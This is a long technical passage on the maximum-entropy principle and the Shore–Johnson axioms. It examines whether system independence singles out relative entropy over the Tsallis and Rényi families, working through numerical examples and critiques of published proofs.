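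*Maxallent* (2012) describes the solutions for all strictly convex ratio-form functionals. As long as every probability is positive, p/q is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the constrained quantities, and each choice of increasing function corresponds to a different functional. In the kangaroo problem, f can therefore be any increasing function, and the condition requires f(1/3 − z) to be the average of f(z) and f(1/3 + z). For each z between 0 and 1/6, some increasing f satisfies this condition. So someone who accepts the ratio form but has no other reason to prefer one functional can defend any answer in that range.

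### A second system that changes the first

So far the information has fixed each system's probabilities, and the functionals have differed only in the correlation they produce between the systems. If the information fixes only a mean, including an unrelated system can also change the probabilities that functionals other than relative entropy assign to the first system.

Suppose a gauge reads −1, 0 or 1, with equal prior probabilities, and we learn that its mean reading is −0.619. If we update by maximizing the sum of the square roots of the probabilities, Lagrange's method requires the three values of 1/√P to be evenly spaced, which gives (0.710, 0.198, 0.091). If we also include a machine known to fail with probability 0.087, and start from a uniform prior over the six joint states, the gauge's probabilities become (0.712, 0.195, 0.093). The mean is still −0.619, but the probability of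 a zero reading falls from 0.198 to 0.195 because we included a machine that has no connection with the gauge.

The change is small, but it comes from a much larger correlation:

| | Reading −1 | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots, gauge alone | 0.710 | 0.198 | 0.091 |
| Square roots, machine included | 0.712 | 0.195 | 0.093 |
| The same, if the machine fails | 0.479 | 0.307 | 0.214 |
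| The same, if it works | 0.734 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Relative entropy, with or without the machine | 0.695 | 0.229 | 0.076 |

Anyone who used the joint distribution and then heard that the machine had failed would expect a mean reading of about −0.27 instead of −0.62.

In the joint problem, 1/√p is evenly spaced across the three gauge readings both when the machine works and when it fails. The total probability of each reading is the sum of its probabilities in these two cases, and 1/√p is not evenly spaced for the sums. With relative entropy, log p is evenly spaced instead, with the same step in both cases. The probabilities in one case are therefore a fixed multiple of those in the other, so their sums have the same proportions.

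This failure is more serious than the correlation between eye colour and handedness. It violates system independence even if we take that to be a requirement on the marginals alone, unless we search only among product distributions.

### The charge of bias

Physicists argued about these correlations because many were already using the functionals that produce them. Constantino Tsallis proposed his entropy in 1988, and maximising it gives power laws, in which extreme values are much more common than under an exponential distribution. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, objected that the method also adds unobserved structure to the result.

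They start from Shore and Johnson's derivation, in which the product rule leads to the logarithm, and run it backwards. Taking the Tsallis entropy as given, they ask how joint probabilities must depend on the marginals u and v. For order α, with a uniform prior, their answer is

p(i, j)^(α−1) = u(i)^(α−1) + v(j)^(α−1) − 1.

They regard every departure from p = uv as a spurious correlation. They make the same objection to the sum of logarithms, which would give the rule 1/p = 1/u + 1/v − 1.

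The left side of the formula from Pressé and colleagues must be the sum of a part for i and a part for j, but they name the wrong parts. For the kangaroos, the rule for logarithms gives a probability of 1/5 for having both traits, instead of 0.130, and the four entries add up to about 1.27. They allow a correcting factor, but after dividing by the total, 38 percent of kangaroos have blue eyes instead of a third. At order 2, the formula gives a probability of −1/3 for having both traits. Pressé and colleagues chose the parts by requiring the product rule to return as α approaches 1, but many other functions also meet that requirement. In the actual solution, both parts depend on the multipliers, and therefore on all the marginals together. The charge of bias still holds because it requires only that the joint probabilities not be products of the marginals, which the calculations for the deliveries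 and the kangaroos show directly.

They advise letting correlations enter through the data or the prior. Suppose two magnets can each point up or down, with equal prior probabilities for the four combinations. Without further information, relative entropy leaves them independent. If a measurement shows that they agree 75 percent of the time, relative entropy assigns 0.375 to each of the two ways of agreeing and 0.125 to each way of disagreeing. If the prior already contains a correlation and the new information concerns each magnet separately, relative entropy multiplies the prior by one factor for each magnet's state. This leaves the ratio p(up, up)p(down, down) / (p(up, down)p(down, up)) unchanged.

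Power laws don't require a special functional either. If k can be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and we fix the mean of log k, relative entropy with a uniform prior gives probabilities proportional to 1/k^η for some η.

*Single Molecule Data Analysis* (Tavakoli, Taylor et al., 2016), a later review co-written by Pressé, objects that users of the Tsallis entropy often fit its order α to the data. The same data then determine both the constraints and the functional, which acts as a prior.

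### Tsallis on strongly correlated systems

Tsallis (2015), in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms*, does not dispute that the axioms lead to the logarithm. He thinks the axioms apply only when one can give information about a system's parts without saying anything about their interactions. In his view, nonadditive entropies are for strongly correlated systems, where this is impossible. *Generalized molecular chaos hypothesis and H-theorem* (2009) had already excluded such systems from the theorem for the same reason.

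Physicists did not always see the axioms as an obstacle to other functionals. Abe and Bagci had earlier cited them in support of a relative entropy of order α, in *Constraints and relative entropies in nonextensive statistical mechanics*. They list system independence among the axioms but take the derivation only as far as the ratio form, which relative entropies of every order have.

Tsallis's main argument is that thermodynamics requires entropy to be extensive, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of elements, N. If each new element multiplies the number of possible states W by the same factor, log W grows in proportion to N and the ordinary entropy is extensive. But correlations can make most combinations impossible. If W is only N², then log W = 2 log N, which grows too slowly to be extensive. The Tsallis entropy of order 1/2 is 2(Σ√p − 1). For W equally probable states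 it equals 2(√W − 1) = 2(N − 1), which grows in proportion to N for large N. So the functional that made the gauge depend on an unrelated machine is extensive in this case, while the ordinary entropy is not.

Tsallis gives a chain of quantum spins at a critical point as an example. At absolute zero the whole chain is in a single definite quantum state, so its entropy is zero. A block of neighbouring spins within it is not, and for the chain he describes, the block's entropy grows in proportion to its length only when the order of the entropy is about 0.08. Tsallis argues that information about the block always interacts with information about the rest of the chain, because measuring one affects the other.

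In *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment on our "Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions"* (2015), Pressé and colleagues answer that Shore and Johnson's method can handle interactions of any strength. For example, maximising the ordinary entropy with the coupling as a constraint gives models of magnets with strongly coupled spins. They also distinguish the functional one maximises from its value at the selected distribution. Only that value is a physical entropy, and whether it is extensive depends on the problem, so extensivity should not decide which functional to maximise.

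A good answer to the argument from growth is that a physicist can select a distribution with relative entropy and then calculate any other entropy of it that she finds useful. The spin chain is not a counterexample either, because system independence applies only when the information does not connect the parts, and the quantum state of the whole chain connects them.

Changing α is also a poor way to represent an interaction. In a magnet without an external field, each spin is equally likely to point up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to line up. If we are told only these probabilities, every α makes two neighbouring spins independent, because the expression for the kangaroos is zero when a probability is 1/2. To make the spins line up, we have to add a constraint on the interaction, as with relative entropy. The correlations that come from changing α depend on how far the separate probabilities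 have moved from the prior, not on how the systems influence each other.

Pressé and colleagues weaken their case when they write that the joint probability must be a product "when systems are independent of each other" and the data for each come separately. Tsallis could accept that, since his systems are not independent. They need the stronger requirement that the joint probability be a product even when nobody knows whether the systems are independent. The kangaroo problem is such a case, because a gene might link eye colour with handedness.

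Tsallis answers the charge that α is arbitrary by noting that theory sometimes supplies its value. For the logistic map, a standard equation for population growth, α is 0.2445 at the onset of chaos. For atoms in a lattice of laser light, a formula gives α from the atoms' recoil energy and the depth of the lattice. He compares fitting α in harder cases to how astronomers fit the orbits of planets without knowing their exact starting conditions. This is a reasonable defence of the choice of α, but it does not justify introducing correlations between independent systems. Calculating α for one system gives no evidence that a second system is connected with it, and the second may have a different α.

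He also objects that fixing the mean of a logarithm gives a power law whose total is infinite. That is true if the variable can take every value from zero to infinity, but for whole numbers from 1 upwards the total is finite whenever η exceeds 1. He complains more generally that any entropy can give any distribution under suitable constraints, so deriving power laws this way proves nothing. He lists many systems that the Tsallis distributions describe well, among them cold atoms, dusty plasmas and particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. By the same reasoning, these successes support the distributions but cannot show which functional to maximise. Jizba and Korbel have since made a different case for families of entropies in physics, by weakening the axiom.

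### Is Rényi entropy a separate case?

Rényi and Tsallis entropies of the same positive order select the same distributions. But Oikonomou and Bagci (2018), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data*, conclude that Rényi entropy violates two of Shore and Johnson's axioms, subset independence and system independence, while Tsallis entropy violates only system independence. They say the axioms test a functional before it is maximised, so two functionals that select the same distributions can satisfy different axioms.

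*Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data* tests for subset independence by checking whether the difference between a functional's derivatives for two states changes with the probability of a third. The Tsallis entropy passes because it is a sum over states. The Rényi entropy fails because it is the logarithm of such a sum, so its derivatives contain the whole sum as a factor. Jizba and Korbel (2019) reply in a comment on the paper that this factor affects only the Lagrange multipliers, not the selected distribution. They are right, because the two entropies are equivalent functionals and Shore and Johnson's axioms concern only the posterior.

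In *Reply to "Comment on 'Rényi entropy yields artificial biases'"* (2019), Oikonomou and Bagci object that the multipliers matter in physics, where one of them should be the inverse of the temperature. They also maximise Rényi entropy of order 0.55 on the positive half-line, then separately on the parts below and above 1, and find that the two separate distributions do not match the whole. But they keep the multiplier at 0.1 in all three calculations, whereas the axiom requires the information about each part, here its mean, to stay the same. When the means are held fixed, the multipliers change and the pieces match the whole at this order too.

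Oikonomou and Bagci also restrict the order to values between 0 and 1, because Rényi entropy is always concave only in that range and they take concavity to be necessary for a unique answer. Concavity is not necessary, because the sum of squared probabilities has only one minimum under constraints on means, and Rényi entropy of order 2 selects the same distribution.

Their conclusion about system independence is correct if the axiom requires a product. In the kangaroo problem, where the product is 1/9, Rényi entropy gives 1/12 at order 2 and 0.122 at order 1/2. Jizba and Korbel respond by adopting the weaker reading of the axiom, which does not require a product.

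Oikonomou and Bagci then try to derive the product from the constraints themselves. If a quantity a depends only on the first system, its mean must be the same whether one calculates it from the joint distribution or from the marginal, so

Σ a(i) [p(i, j) − u(i)v(j)] = 0.

The equation holds for every joint distribution with the right marginals, because summing over j turns both terms in the brackets into u(i). They are therefore wrong to assert that it always holds only if p(i, j) = u(i)v(j). The kangaroo tables with 1/12 and 1/9 in the corner both satisfy the equation.

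## Karbelkar and Uffink: consistency alone allows a family of functionals

In *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference* (1986), Karbelkar concluded that consistency, properly applied, allows a class of functionals that is essentially the order-α family, which includes relative entropy. Uffink arrived at the same class in an article first published in 1995 and described it using the Rényi entropies.

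### When two treatments have to agree

Shore and Johnson's demand that two ways of solving a problem give the same answer is only reasonable if both ways use the same information. The engineer's two suppliers will deliver on time with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7. If she treats them separately, she gets one distribution for each delivery. To find the probability that both are on time, she has to multiply, which is right only if the deliveries are independent. If she instead searches all the joint tables with these marginals, she doesn't assume independence. Multiplying gives 0.56, and minimising the sum of squares over the tables gives 0.5. These answers are not inconsistent, because only the first calculation assumes independence.

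Consistency does not favour the logarithm, whether or not she knows that the suppliers are independent. If she knows they are, she should use this in the joint treatment too, so only product distributions are candidates. The deliveries then have one possible table, the one with 0.56, and every functional selects it. If she does not know, the separate treatment gives her two marginals but no probability for both deliveries, so there is no value for the joint table to contradict.

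This dilemma is the best argument for Karbelkar and Uffink's position, and it also affects some later attempts to say when the product rule applies. Korbel considers the rule appropriate when the supplied information includes the independence of the systems. But that information already forces the product, whichever functional one uses. The rule singles out relative entropy only if the search includes correlated distributions and the functional alone has to exclude them.

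Shore and Johnson have a partial defence. Their theorem covers only convex sets of candidates, so it does not apply when the information is "these systems are independent". Searching only among independent distributions is therefore a different problem from the one in their axiom. This defence settles what the axiom means, but they still need a reason other than consistency to accept it.

### Why the whole family passes

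With fixed marginals the restricted search is trivial. To test a functional, we need information that leaves each system's distribution open, such as a mean. For a product candidate and a product prior, the sum that defines the order-α family splits into two factors:

Σ (p₁p₂)^α (q₁q₂)^(1−α) = [Σ p₁^α q₁^(1−α)] × [Σ p₂^α q₂^(1−α)].

Both factors are positive, and information about the first system restricts only p₁. The best p₁ is therefore the one that updating the first system alone would give, whatever p₂ is, and likewise for p₂. The joint posterior is thus P₁P₂. At α = 1 and α = 0, the scores of the two systems add instead of multiplying, but the result is the same. The argument uses no derivatives and works for any kind of information about each system.

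In the restricted search, adding an unrelated machine no longer changes the gauge's probabilities. The machine only multiplies the sum of square roots by a constant, so the probability of a zero reading stays at 0.198, the same as for the gauge alone.

Some functionals fail the consistency requirement. One example is relative entropy plus a sum of squares, D(p||q) + Σ p²/q. In the inspector's problem, with a prior of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and a mean of 1.25 defects, minimising this functional gives two defects a probability of 0.485. Suppose we also include a machine that we know to be independent of the component, and whose failure probability has just risen from 0.1 to 0.9. For a product candidate, the sums of squares for the two systems multiply, while their relative entropies add. The machine's large change therefore gives the component's sum of squares about eight times as much weight as before,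 and the probability of two defects falls to 0.479.

### Uffink's theorem

*q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) credits Uffink with finding a hidden assumption in Shore and Johnson's proof, that the joint posterior factorises. But the formula of their axiom states this product explicitly, so Uffink's complaint that the uniqueness proofs assume too much fits their proof better than the charge of a hidden assumption. Karbelkar's paper also cites a 1984 uniqueness proof by Tikochinsky, Tishby and Levine, so the dispute was never only about Shore and Johnson.

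Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, state Uffink's positive result as a theorem about finite sets of states with a uniform prior. A method satisfies the Shore and Johnson axioms, with system independence in its weaker sense, if and only if it maximises

(Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

for some α > 0, or a strictly increasing function of this expression. As α approaches 1, the expression approaches the exponential of Shannon's entropy. Its logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order α.

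The "if" half depends on the restricted search, because the machine does change the gauge's probabilities once correlated candidates are allowed.

In the "only if" half, subset independence already reduces the ratio-form functionals to the order-α family, as the analysis of the 1980 proof showed. Every member of the family then passes the restricted search, so under this reading system independence excludes no functional that the other axioms allow. Shore and Johnson wanted the axiom to determine the functional, so they understandably gave it a stronger form.

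The condition α > 0 is also less well justified than it looks. Jizba and Korbel exclude the sum of logarithms, which corresponds to α = 0, because they think it violates the axiom that the distribution should be uniform when there is no information. But Σ log pᵢ satisfies this axiom, since for probabilities that add up to 1 it is largest when they are all equal. Orders below 0 also satisfy it if one minimises Σ pᵢ^α. A better reason to require α > 0 is that the other functionals become infinite when a state has probability zero, so they cannot handle an ordinary observation that rules out a state.

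Ferro and colleagues advise practitioners to choose from this family instead of using Shannon's entropy when systems are strongly correlated. The restricted search applies to systems that we know to be independent, so it does not support that advice.

### Caticha and Giffin's proof

In their reply, *Updating Probabilities* (2006), Caticha and Giffin accept the objectors' version of the axiom and still try to derive the logarithm from it. Caticha's earlier axiom covered systems "believed" to be independent. Caticha and Giffin replace this with systems "known" to be independent and search only among product distributions. They consider the new axiom more convincing because it is an explicit requirement of consistency.

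Karbelkar had shown that every member of the family satisfies this requirement for identical systems, and conjectured that perhaps nothing else does. Caticha and Giffin set out to prove the conjecture, starting from a ratio-form functional Σ qφ(p/q). With u, r₁ and r₂ as in Shore and Johnson's proof, information that fixes the mean of a quantity a₁ in the first system gives

u(r₁) = λ₁a₁ + μ₁.

For the second system they take information that fixes its distribution completely, at P₂. The joint candidates are then p₁P₂, with only p₁ free. Varying p₁ gives

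Σⱼ P₂(j) u(r₁r₂(j)) = λa₁ + μ

for each state of the first system. The multipliers λ and μ may depend on P₂, but r₁ may not, because the second system must make no difference to the first. Next they change P₂ slightly. The left side then changes at a rate that involves u and its derivative, and after using the earlier condition to eliminate a₁, they obtain

u(r₁r₂) + r₁r₂u′(r₁r₂) = A(r₂)u(r₁) + B(r₂),

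where A and B are unknown functions. Caticha and Giffin find them by assuming that the systems are identical and exchanging their labels. There is a shorter way: setting r₂ = 1 immediately gives

r u′(r) = ηu(r) + κ,

with η = A(1) − 1 and κ = B(1). The solutions are powers, u(r) = c r^η plus a constant, or a logarithm if η = 0. Integrating a power r^η gives r^(η+1), so their η is α − 1. The case η = −1 is the reversed divergence.

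### A functional the proof overlooks

The sum of relative entropy and its reverse, D(p||q) + D(q||p), passes the test but is not equivalent to any member of the family. Both terms add up over independent systems, so in the restricted search one minimises the sum by minimising it for each system separately. This contradicts what the proof would establish, that nothing outside the family passes.

The error occurs where P₂ changes. The probabilities in P₂ must still add up to 1, so if one state gains a little, another must lose it. The condition therefore concerns only the difference between two states. If s and t are their ratios of posterior to prior, and g(r) stands for u(r) + r u′(r), the correct equation is

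g(r₁s) − g(r₁t) = A u(r₁) + B,

where A and B depend on s and t. Caticha and Giffin handle the normalisation of P₂ with a multiplier that they treat as a constant, although it can vary with the state of the first system. For the sum of the two divergences, u(r) = log r + 1 − 1/r and g(r) = log r + 2. The difference is log(s/t), which does not depend on r₁ at all, so the equation holds with A = 0.

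We can repair the proof. Setting t = 1 and letting s approach 1 turns the corrected equation into

r²u″(r) + 2r u′(r) = k u(r) + m,

with constants k and m. Its solutions combine two powers, r^η and r^(−1−η), where η(η + 1) = k. Substituting them back into the equation before the limit shows that the two powers can't occur together unless k = 0, when the solutions are combinations of log r, 1/r and a constant. So the restricted search allows the order-α family and also every sum of D(p||q) and D(q||p) with positive weights. These sums are the linear combinations that Johnson had found in 1979 when he looked for additive measures.

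Shore and Johnson's subset independence removes the additional functionals, so Uffink's theorem does not have this problem. Caticha and Giffin's locality axiom allows them, because it requires only that probabilities conditional on a set of states stay the same when the information does not refer to that set, and every ratio-form functional satisfies this.

### One order for every system

The objectors could say, as Tsallis does, that different systems call for different orders. Caticha and Giffin reply by using independence again. They argue that the order cannot depend on who is making the inference, because two people with the same prior and the same information must reach the same conclusion, so it must be a property of the system. If a system on Earth has order α₁ and an independent one in a distant galaxy has order α₂, a joint analysis must use a single order α, and it agrees with the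 separate analyses only if α equals both α₁ and α₂. Any other system that is independent of the one in the galaxy must also have this order, even if it is correlated with the first system on Earth, so every system has the same α.

Suppose the inspector has two independent components, each with the same prior and reported mean as in her original problem. If she uses order 1/2 for the first and order 2 for the second, the probability of two defects is 0.510 for the first and 0.477 for the second. A joint analysis of order α treats both components alike, so it cannot reproduce both results.

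But nothing in consistency requires the joint analysis to use a single order. The Rényi divergence of order α,

(1/(α − 1)) log Σ p^α q^(1−α),

is additive for independent systems and, for positive orders, selects the same posterior as the corresponding member of the family. The inspector could add the divergence of order 1/2 for the first component to the divergence of order 2 for the second, and minimise the total over product distributions. She would get 0.510 and 0.477, exactly as she did separately.

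To exclude this, Caticha and Giffin need Skilling's assumption that one functional applies to every problem. They state it openly at the start of their paper, and it has some merit, because Caticha's worry about composite systems is partly justified. One can add the divergences of independent parts, but the sum is defined only for product distributions. If the inspector later learns that both components came from the same faulty batch, she has no rule for choosing a correlated distribution. This is a serious practical disadvantage, but it is not the contradiction that the galaxy argument was supposed to establish.

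### Letting thermodynamics choose the order

Even if all systems share one order α, independence does not determine its value. Caticha and Giffin propose to determine it by experiment. Jaynes had derived statistical mechanics, and with it thermodynamics, by maximising Shannon's entropy, which corresponds to α = 1. Caticha and Giffin call it "an experimental fact without any known exceptions" that α = 1 works for systems in or near thermal equilibrium, including every system for which it is useful to define a temperature. If α is universal and equals 1 for a gas, it equals 1 everywhere. *Maximum Entropy* (2009) presents the same argument in nearly the same words.

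The evidence is impressive, but the result now depends on it. Shore and Johnson claimed to derive the logarithm from a requirement on reasoning. Here the requirement allows more than one functional, and the choice between them rests on the behaviour of gases. If an engineer asked why she should use relative entropy for late deliveries, we would have to tell her that it works for heat, and that deliveries and heat must share an order because one functional serves for all problems. If she doubts that they must share an order, she has no reason to accept the evidence from heat as relevant to deliveries.

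An experiment also can't establish that α is exactly 1. If α were 1.001, with equal prior probabilities and a fixed mean energy, the probability of a state would fall with its energy as (1 − 0.001x)^1000 instead of e^(−x), where x is the energy divided by the temperature in suitable units. The two differ by about 0.05 percent at x = 1 and by about 5 percent at x = 10. Precise measurements could rule out 1.001, but some values closer to 1 would always remain, and the functional equation in Shore and Johnson's proof excludes them all.

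The success of the exponential distribution supports α = 1 only if we also agree on the constraint. Minimising the sum of squares gives the same distribution if one fixes the mean of e^(−x), at a suitable value, instead of the mean of x. Nobody would choose that constraint for a gas, since energy, unlike e^(−x), is conserved and can be measured directly. Still, the experiment tests the functional and the constraint together. Caticha relies on the same flexibility when he attributes the successes of rival entropies to relative entropy with different constraints.

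As an exception, Jizba and Korbel cite the momenta of particles from proton collisions, which fit an order slightly different from 1. They attribute this to a temperature that varies between collisions, so the data do not come from a single system in equilibrium and do not contradict Caticha and Giffin's claim as worded.

Anyone who accepts α = 1 on these grounds also gets the stronger axiom, since relative entropy satisfies it. But they would be deriving the product from thermodynamics, whereas Shore and Johnson derived the logarithm from the product. Caticha's 2021 derivation again starts from the product, as a default, and no longer needs thermodynamics to select α.

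### Dimitrov's three researchers

In *On Shannon-Jaynes Entropy and Fisher Information* (2007), the physicist Vesselin Dimitrov agrees with the objectors about the axioms but finds another way to derive relative entropy. He first objects to a step in Shore and Johnson's 1980 proof. Near the end of an appendix, they treat two functionals, F and H, as interchangeable because one is an increasing function of the other, and continue with F alone. Dimitrov argues that requiring F to be additive is not the same as requiring H to be additive, and that they missed the Rényi family as a result.

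He is right about additivity. The sum Σ p^α q^(1−α) is not additive for independent systems, but its logarithm is, so a proof that required additivity of sums over states would wrongly exclude the family. Shore and Johnson's proof does not require additivity. Their axiom concerns the posterior, which is the same for F and H, and requiring that posterior to be a product rules out both.

Dimitrov's own axioms do start from additivity. They also allow the functional to depend on how steeply p/q changes from point to point, which adds a second parameter. He removes this parameter by requiring agreement with Bayes' rule, which leaves the Rényi family. He also points out that the parameter would change with the units used to measure x.

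To choose within this family, Dimitrov imagines researchers who share a joint prior for two variables, x and y. Researcher A measures the mean of a function of x and updates. B does the same for a function of y. They then read each other's papers and update again. C does no experiments, reads both papers and updates on the two results at once. He requires all three to reach the same posterior. Each update multiplies the prior by a function F of the measured quantity, so A and B end up with a product F(z₁)F(z₂), while C has F(z₁ + z₂). These agree only if F is an exponential, which means α = 1.

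For an independent prior this works, and it is the argument for the product from two reports that arrive one after the other. With a correlated prior it fails even for relative entropy. Suppose two machines both fail with probability 0.3, each fails alone with probability 0.1, and neither fails with probability 0.5. A learns that the first machine's failure probability is 0.6, and B learns that the second's is 0.7. After reading each other's results and updating by relative entropy, they disagree with each other and with C:

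| Researcher | Order of the reports | Probability that both machines fail |
|---|---|---|
| A | first machine, then second | 0.610 |
| B | second machine, then first | 0.548 |
| C | both at once | 0.544 |

A's second update has also raised the first machine's failure probability from 0.6 to 0.70, which contradicts the report A started with. Dimitrov overlooks this case, but he admits a similar failure when the researchers measure two functions of the same variable. He concludes that relative entropy is "the closest one can get to a consistent inference scheme", but that it too is not fully consistent.

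The usual way to avoid such disagreements is to keep the original prior and impose every report that still holds. Dimitrov attributes this advice to Giffin and Caticha, and complains that it makes the prior obsolete as a record of what one has learned. Following it also makes his test useless for choosing a functional. If A and B go back to the original prior and impose the two reports together, they do the same calculation as C, so they agree with C under any functional that gives a unique answer.

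Karbelkar's view of the prior fits this practice. He thinks it can be regarded as a geometric factor that describes the coordinate system, rather than as information of the same kind as measured means. On that view there is little reason to replace the prior with a posterior when the next report arrives, so an objector who holds it can reject Dimitrov's condition without being inconsistent. In a separate conference abstract, *Critical Analysis of Some Entropy Characterizations*, Dimitrov finds fault with Karbelkar's and Uffink's arguments and with several uniqueness proofs, including one by Paris and Vencovská. He still agrees with the objectors that reasonable requirements narrow the choice to the Rényi family and no further.

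## Jizba and Korbel: a weaker axiom for correlated systems

Under Uffink's theorem, every order α above 0 satisfies the Shore and Johnson axioms, provided that the search covers only product distributions. In a 2019 letter, the physicists Petr Jizba and Jan Korbel argued for using the same family for systems that may be correlated. Much of the later work on the family builds on this letter.

### Strong system independence as a separate axiom

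Jizba and Korbel start from the hard-to-dispute point that information that doesn't mention an interaction is not evidence that there is none. The engineer may have a separate report on each supplier, neither mentioning the other, even though both suppliers' trucks use the same road. Shore and Johnson nevertheless require the joint distribution to be a product. Jizba and Korbel treat this requirement as an extra axiom, strong system independence, which goes beyond the demand that separate and joint treatment agree. The extra axiom restricts the choice to Shannon's entropy, where otherwise an entropy of any positive order would be allowed.

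The separate name is useful, although the product was already in Shore and Johnson's formula. The new axiom, as worded in the letter, is too broad. It allows us to treat any two disjoint subsystems as independent, whatever the prior and the information. Taken literally, that would make two magnets independent even after a measurement showed that they agree 75 percent of the time. Shore and Johnson's version applies only to a product prior and separate information.

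In a supplement to the preprint, Jizba and Korbel try to derive the family without assuming a product. They write the functional as a sum of terms g(p) and get two equations with the same right-hand side. One has g′(P(i, j)) on the left, and the other has g′(P₁(i))g′(P₂(j)), where P₁ and P₂ are the marginals. From these they conclude that

g′(P₁(i)P₂(j)) = g′(P₁(i)) g′(P₂(j)),

whose solutions are powers. But this step replaces P(i, j) with P₁(i)P₂(j), which is the product that the proof was supposed to do without. The second equation has a problem of its own. Its right side is a part for i plus a part for j, and a product of two factors can have that form only if one of the factors is constant, so one system would have to stay uniform.

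The theorem holds if only product distributions are candidates. But then every joint posterior is a product, so no order produces the correlations that Jizba and Korbel want to allow. Under the other reading, correlated distributions are also candidates, and each system's own probabilities only have to match those from a separate analysis. Most of the family fails that test. At order 1/2, including an unrelated machine changed the probability of a zero reading on the gauge from 0.198 to 0.195. In general, Lagrange's method makes P^(α−1) the sum of a term that depends on i and a term that depends on j, and the marginals match the separate solutions for every choice of means only at orders 1 and 2. Order 2 passes only if no joint probability would have to be negative. So neither reading gives both a whole family of orders and correlated posteriors.

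### The composition rule

To describe the correlations, the letter gives a rule for building the joint posterior from the separate ones. It uses the expression from Uffink's theorem:

U(p) = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

This is an effective number of states. For n equally probable states it equals n at every order, and it is smaller when the probabilities are uneven. The rule is

[P(i, j)U(P)]^(α−1) − 1 = {[P₁(i)U(P₁)]^(α−1) − 1} + {[P₂(j)U(P₂)]^(α−1) − 1}.

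Jizba and Korbel's rule resembles the one that Pressé and colleagues proposed, except that it first multiplies each probability by an effective number of states. As α approaches 1, it becomes the product rule.

We can test it on the two deliveries, which are on time with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7. At order 2, U is 1 divided by the sum of squares, so U(P₁) = 1/0.68 and U(P₂) = 1/0.58. For both deliveries on time, the rule gives 0.8/0.68 + 0.7/0.58 − 1 = 1.383. The actual joint solution was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, with U(P) = 1/0.38, so the correct value is 0.5/0.38 = 1.316. The other three combinations are also wrong:

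| Deliveries | P(i, j)U(P) by the rule | P(i, j)U(P) in the joint solution |
|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 1.383 | 1.316 |
| Only the first on time | 0.694 | 0.789 |
| Only the second on time | 0.501 | 0.526 |
| Both late | −0.189 | 0 |

The last row would require a negative probability. Jizba and Korbel define their operation so that negative results become zero, but the result then contradicts both reports. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the suppliers are on time with probabilities 0.806 and 0.731.

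The error comes from the Lagrange multipliers. In the preprint, each constraint has the same multiplier in the joint problem as in its separate problem. Shore and Johnson's proof showed that this holds for relative entropy, but it usually fails for other orders. For the deliveries at order 2, and apart from a common factor, the first supplier's multiplier falls from 0.88 to 0.79 and the second's from 0.69 to 0.53. (These are the multipliers for the Rényi entropy, the logarithm of U. With U itself, carrying them over would not lead to the printed rule.) The journal version has a different joint equation, in which both constraints share a single multiplier. That equation would suit an engineer who knew only the sum of the two probabilities. *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* nevertheless repeats the composition rule unchanged.

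### Reading α off a correlation

Jizba and Korbel use the rule to connect α with weak correlation. Let P(i, j) = (1 + ε(i, j))P₁(i)P₂(j), where the numbers ε are small and leave the marginals alone. Their result is

α ≈ 1 − 2⟨ε²⟩ / ⟨ε (log P₁P₂)²⟩,

with averages taken over the product P₁P₂. They interpret the top of the fraction as the strength of the correlation and the bottom as a change in heat capacity.

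This formula is correct, because we can derive it without the faulty rule. For α near 1 and a uniform prior, Lagrange's method shows that log P + ½(α − 1)(log P)² is the sum of a term that depends only on i and a term that depends only on j. Multiplying by εP₁P₂ and summing over all states eliminates both terms, since ε does not alter the marginals, and leaves the formula. At order 1.1, the probability that both deliveries are on time is 0.5559 instead of 0.56, and putting the resulting table into the formula gives back 1.105.

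Its use is more doubtful. Someone has to know the correlation before she can calculate α, and if she knows it she can impose it as a constraint and use relative entropy. Nor can one number represent every weak correlation. To first order, the family produces only

ε(i, j) = −(α − 1)(log P₁(i) + H₁)(log P₂(j) + H₂),

where H₁ and H₂ are the Shannon entropies of the marginals. The marginals therefore determine the whole pattern, and α only its size and sign.

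If every state of each system is equally probable, the denominator is zero. This happens for the magnets without an external field. Every order makes them independent, however strongly they interact. *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* states that the correlation coefficient is zero only at α = 1, which overlooks such cases.

### Counting the states

Jizba and Korbel expect the product rule to fail where the number of possible states, W, does not grow exponentially with the size of the system. They reason from typical states. For large n, nearly all the probability in n independent draws from a distribution with Shannon entropy H lies on about e^(nH) sequences. If the posterior for two systems is a product, their entropies add and these effective numbers of states multiply. Jizba and Korbel extend this to all the states, so that W(N + M) = W(N)W(M) for systems of N and M parts.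 Only exponential growth satisfies this equation. When the growth is unknown, they recommend the whole family because using it requires no assumption about W.

Ferro and colleagues illustrate slow growth with a chain of bits that changes value only a fixed number of times. A chain of ten bits with exactly two changes has 72 possible states instead of 1,024. If both changes fall in the first five bits, the last five must all be the same. With equal probabilities for the 72 states, the two halves are therefore correlated before any new information arrives. Shore and Johnson's axiom starts from a product prior, so it does not apply. Relative entropy with the equal-probability prior over the 72 states gives the impossible chains probability zero and keeps the dependence between the halves. There is no need to change the functional, and a different one would still require listing the 72 states,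 because calculating a sum over states requires knowing how many there are.

The number of states can also grow faster than exponentially without any correlation. Somazzi and Garlaschelli give the example of random graphs, in which each pair of n points may or may not be joined by an edge. There are 2^(n(n−1)/2) graphs, so 10 points allow 2^45 and 20 points allow 2^190, far more than the square of 2^45. The excess comes from the 100 possible edges between the two groups of 10, and all the edges can still be independent. Somazzi and Garlaschelli consider Shannon's entropy appropriate here. They conclude that unusual growth should be accounted for in the constraints and the count of states, not in the formula for entropy, which is a better diagnosis than the letter's.

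### Two qubits

The letter's first example comes from quantum mechanics. A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states. The joint state of two qubits is separable if it is a mixture of states in which each qubit has its own state. Otherwise, the qubits are entangled. Qubits in a separable state can still be correlated in the ordinary way, as the lateness of two deliveries can be.

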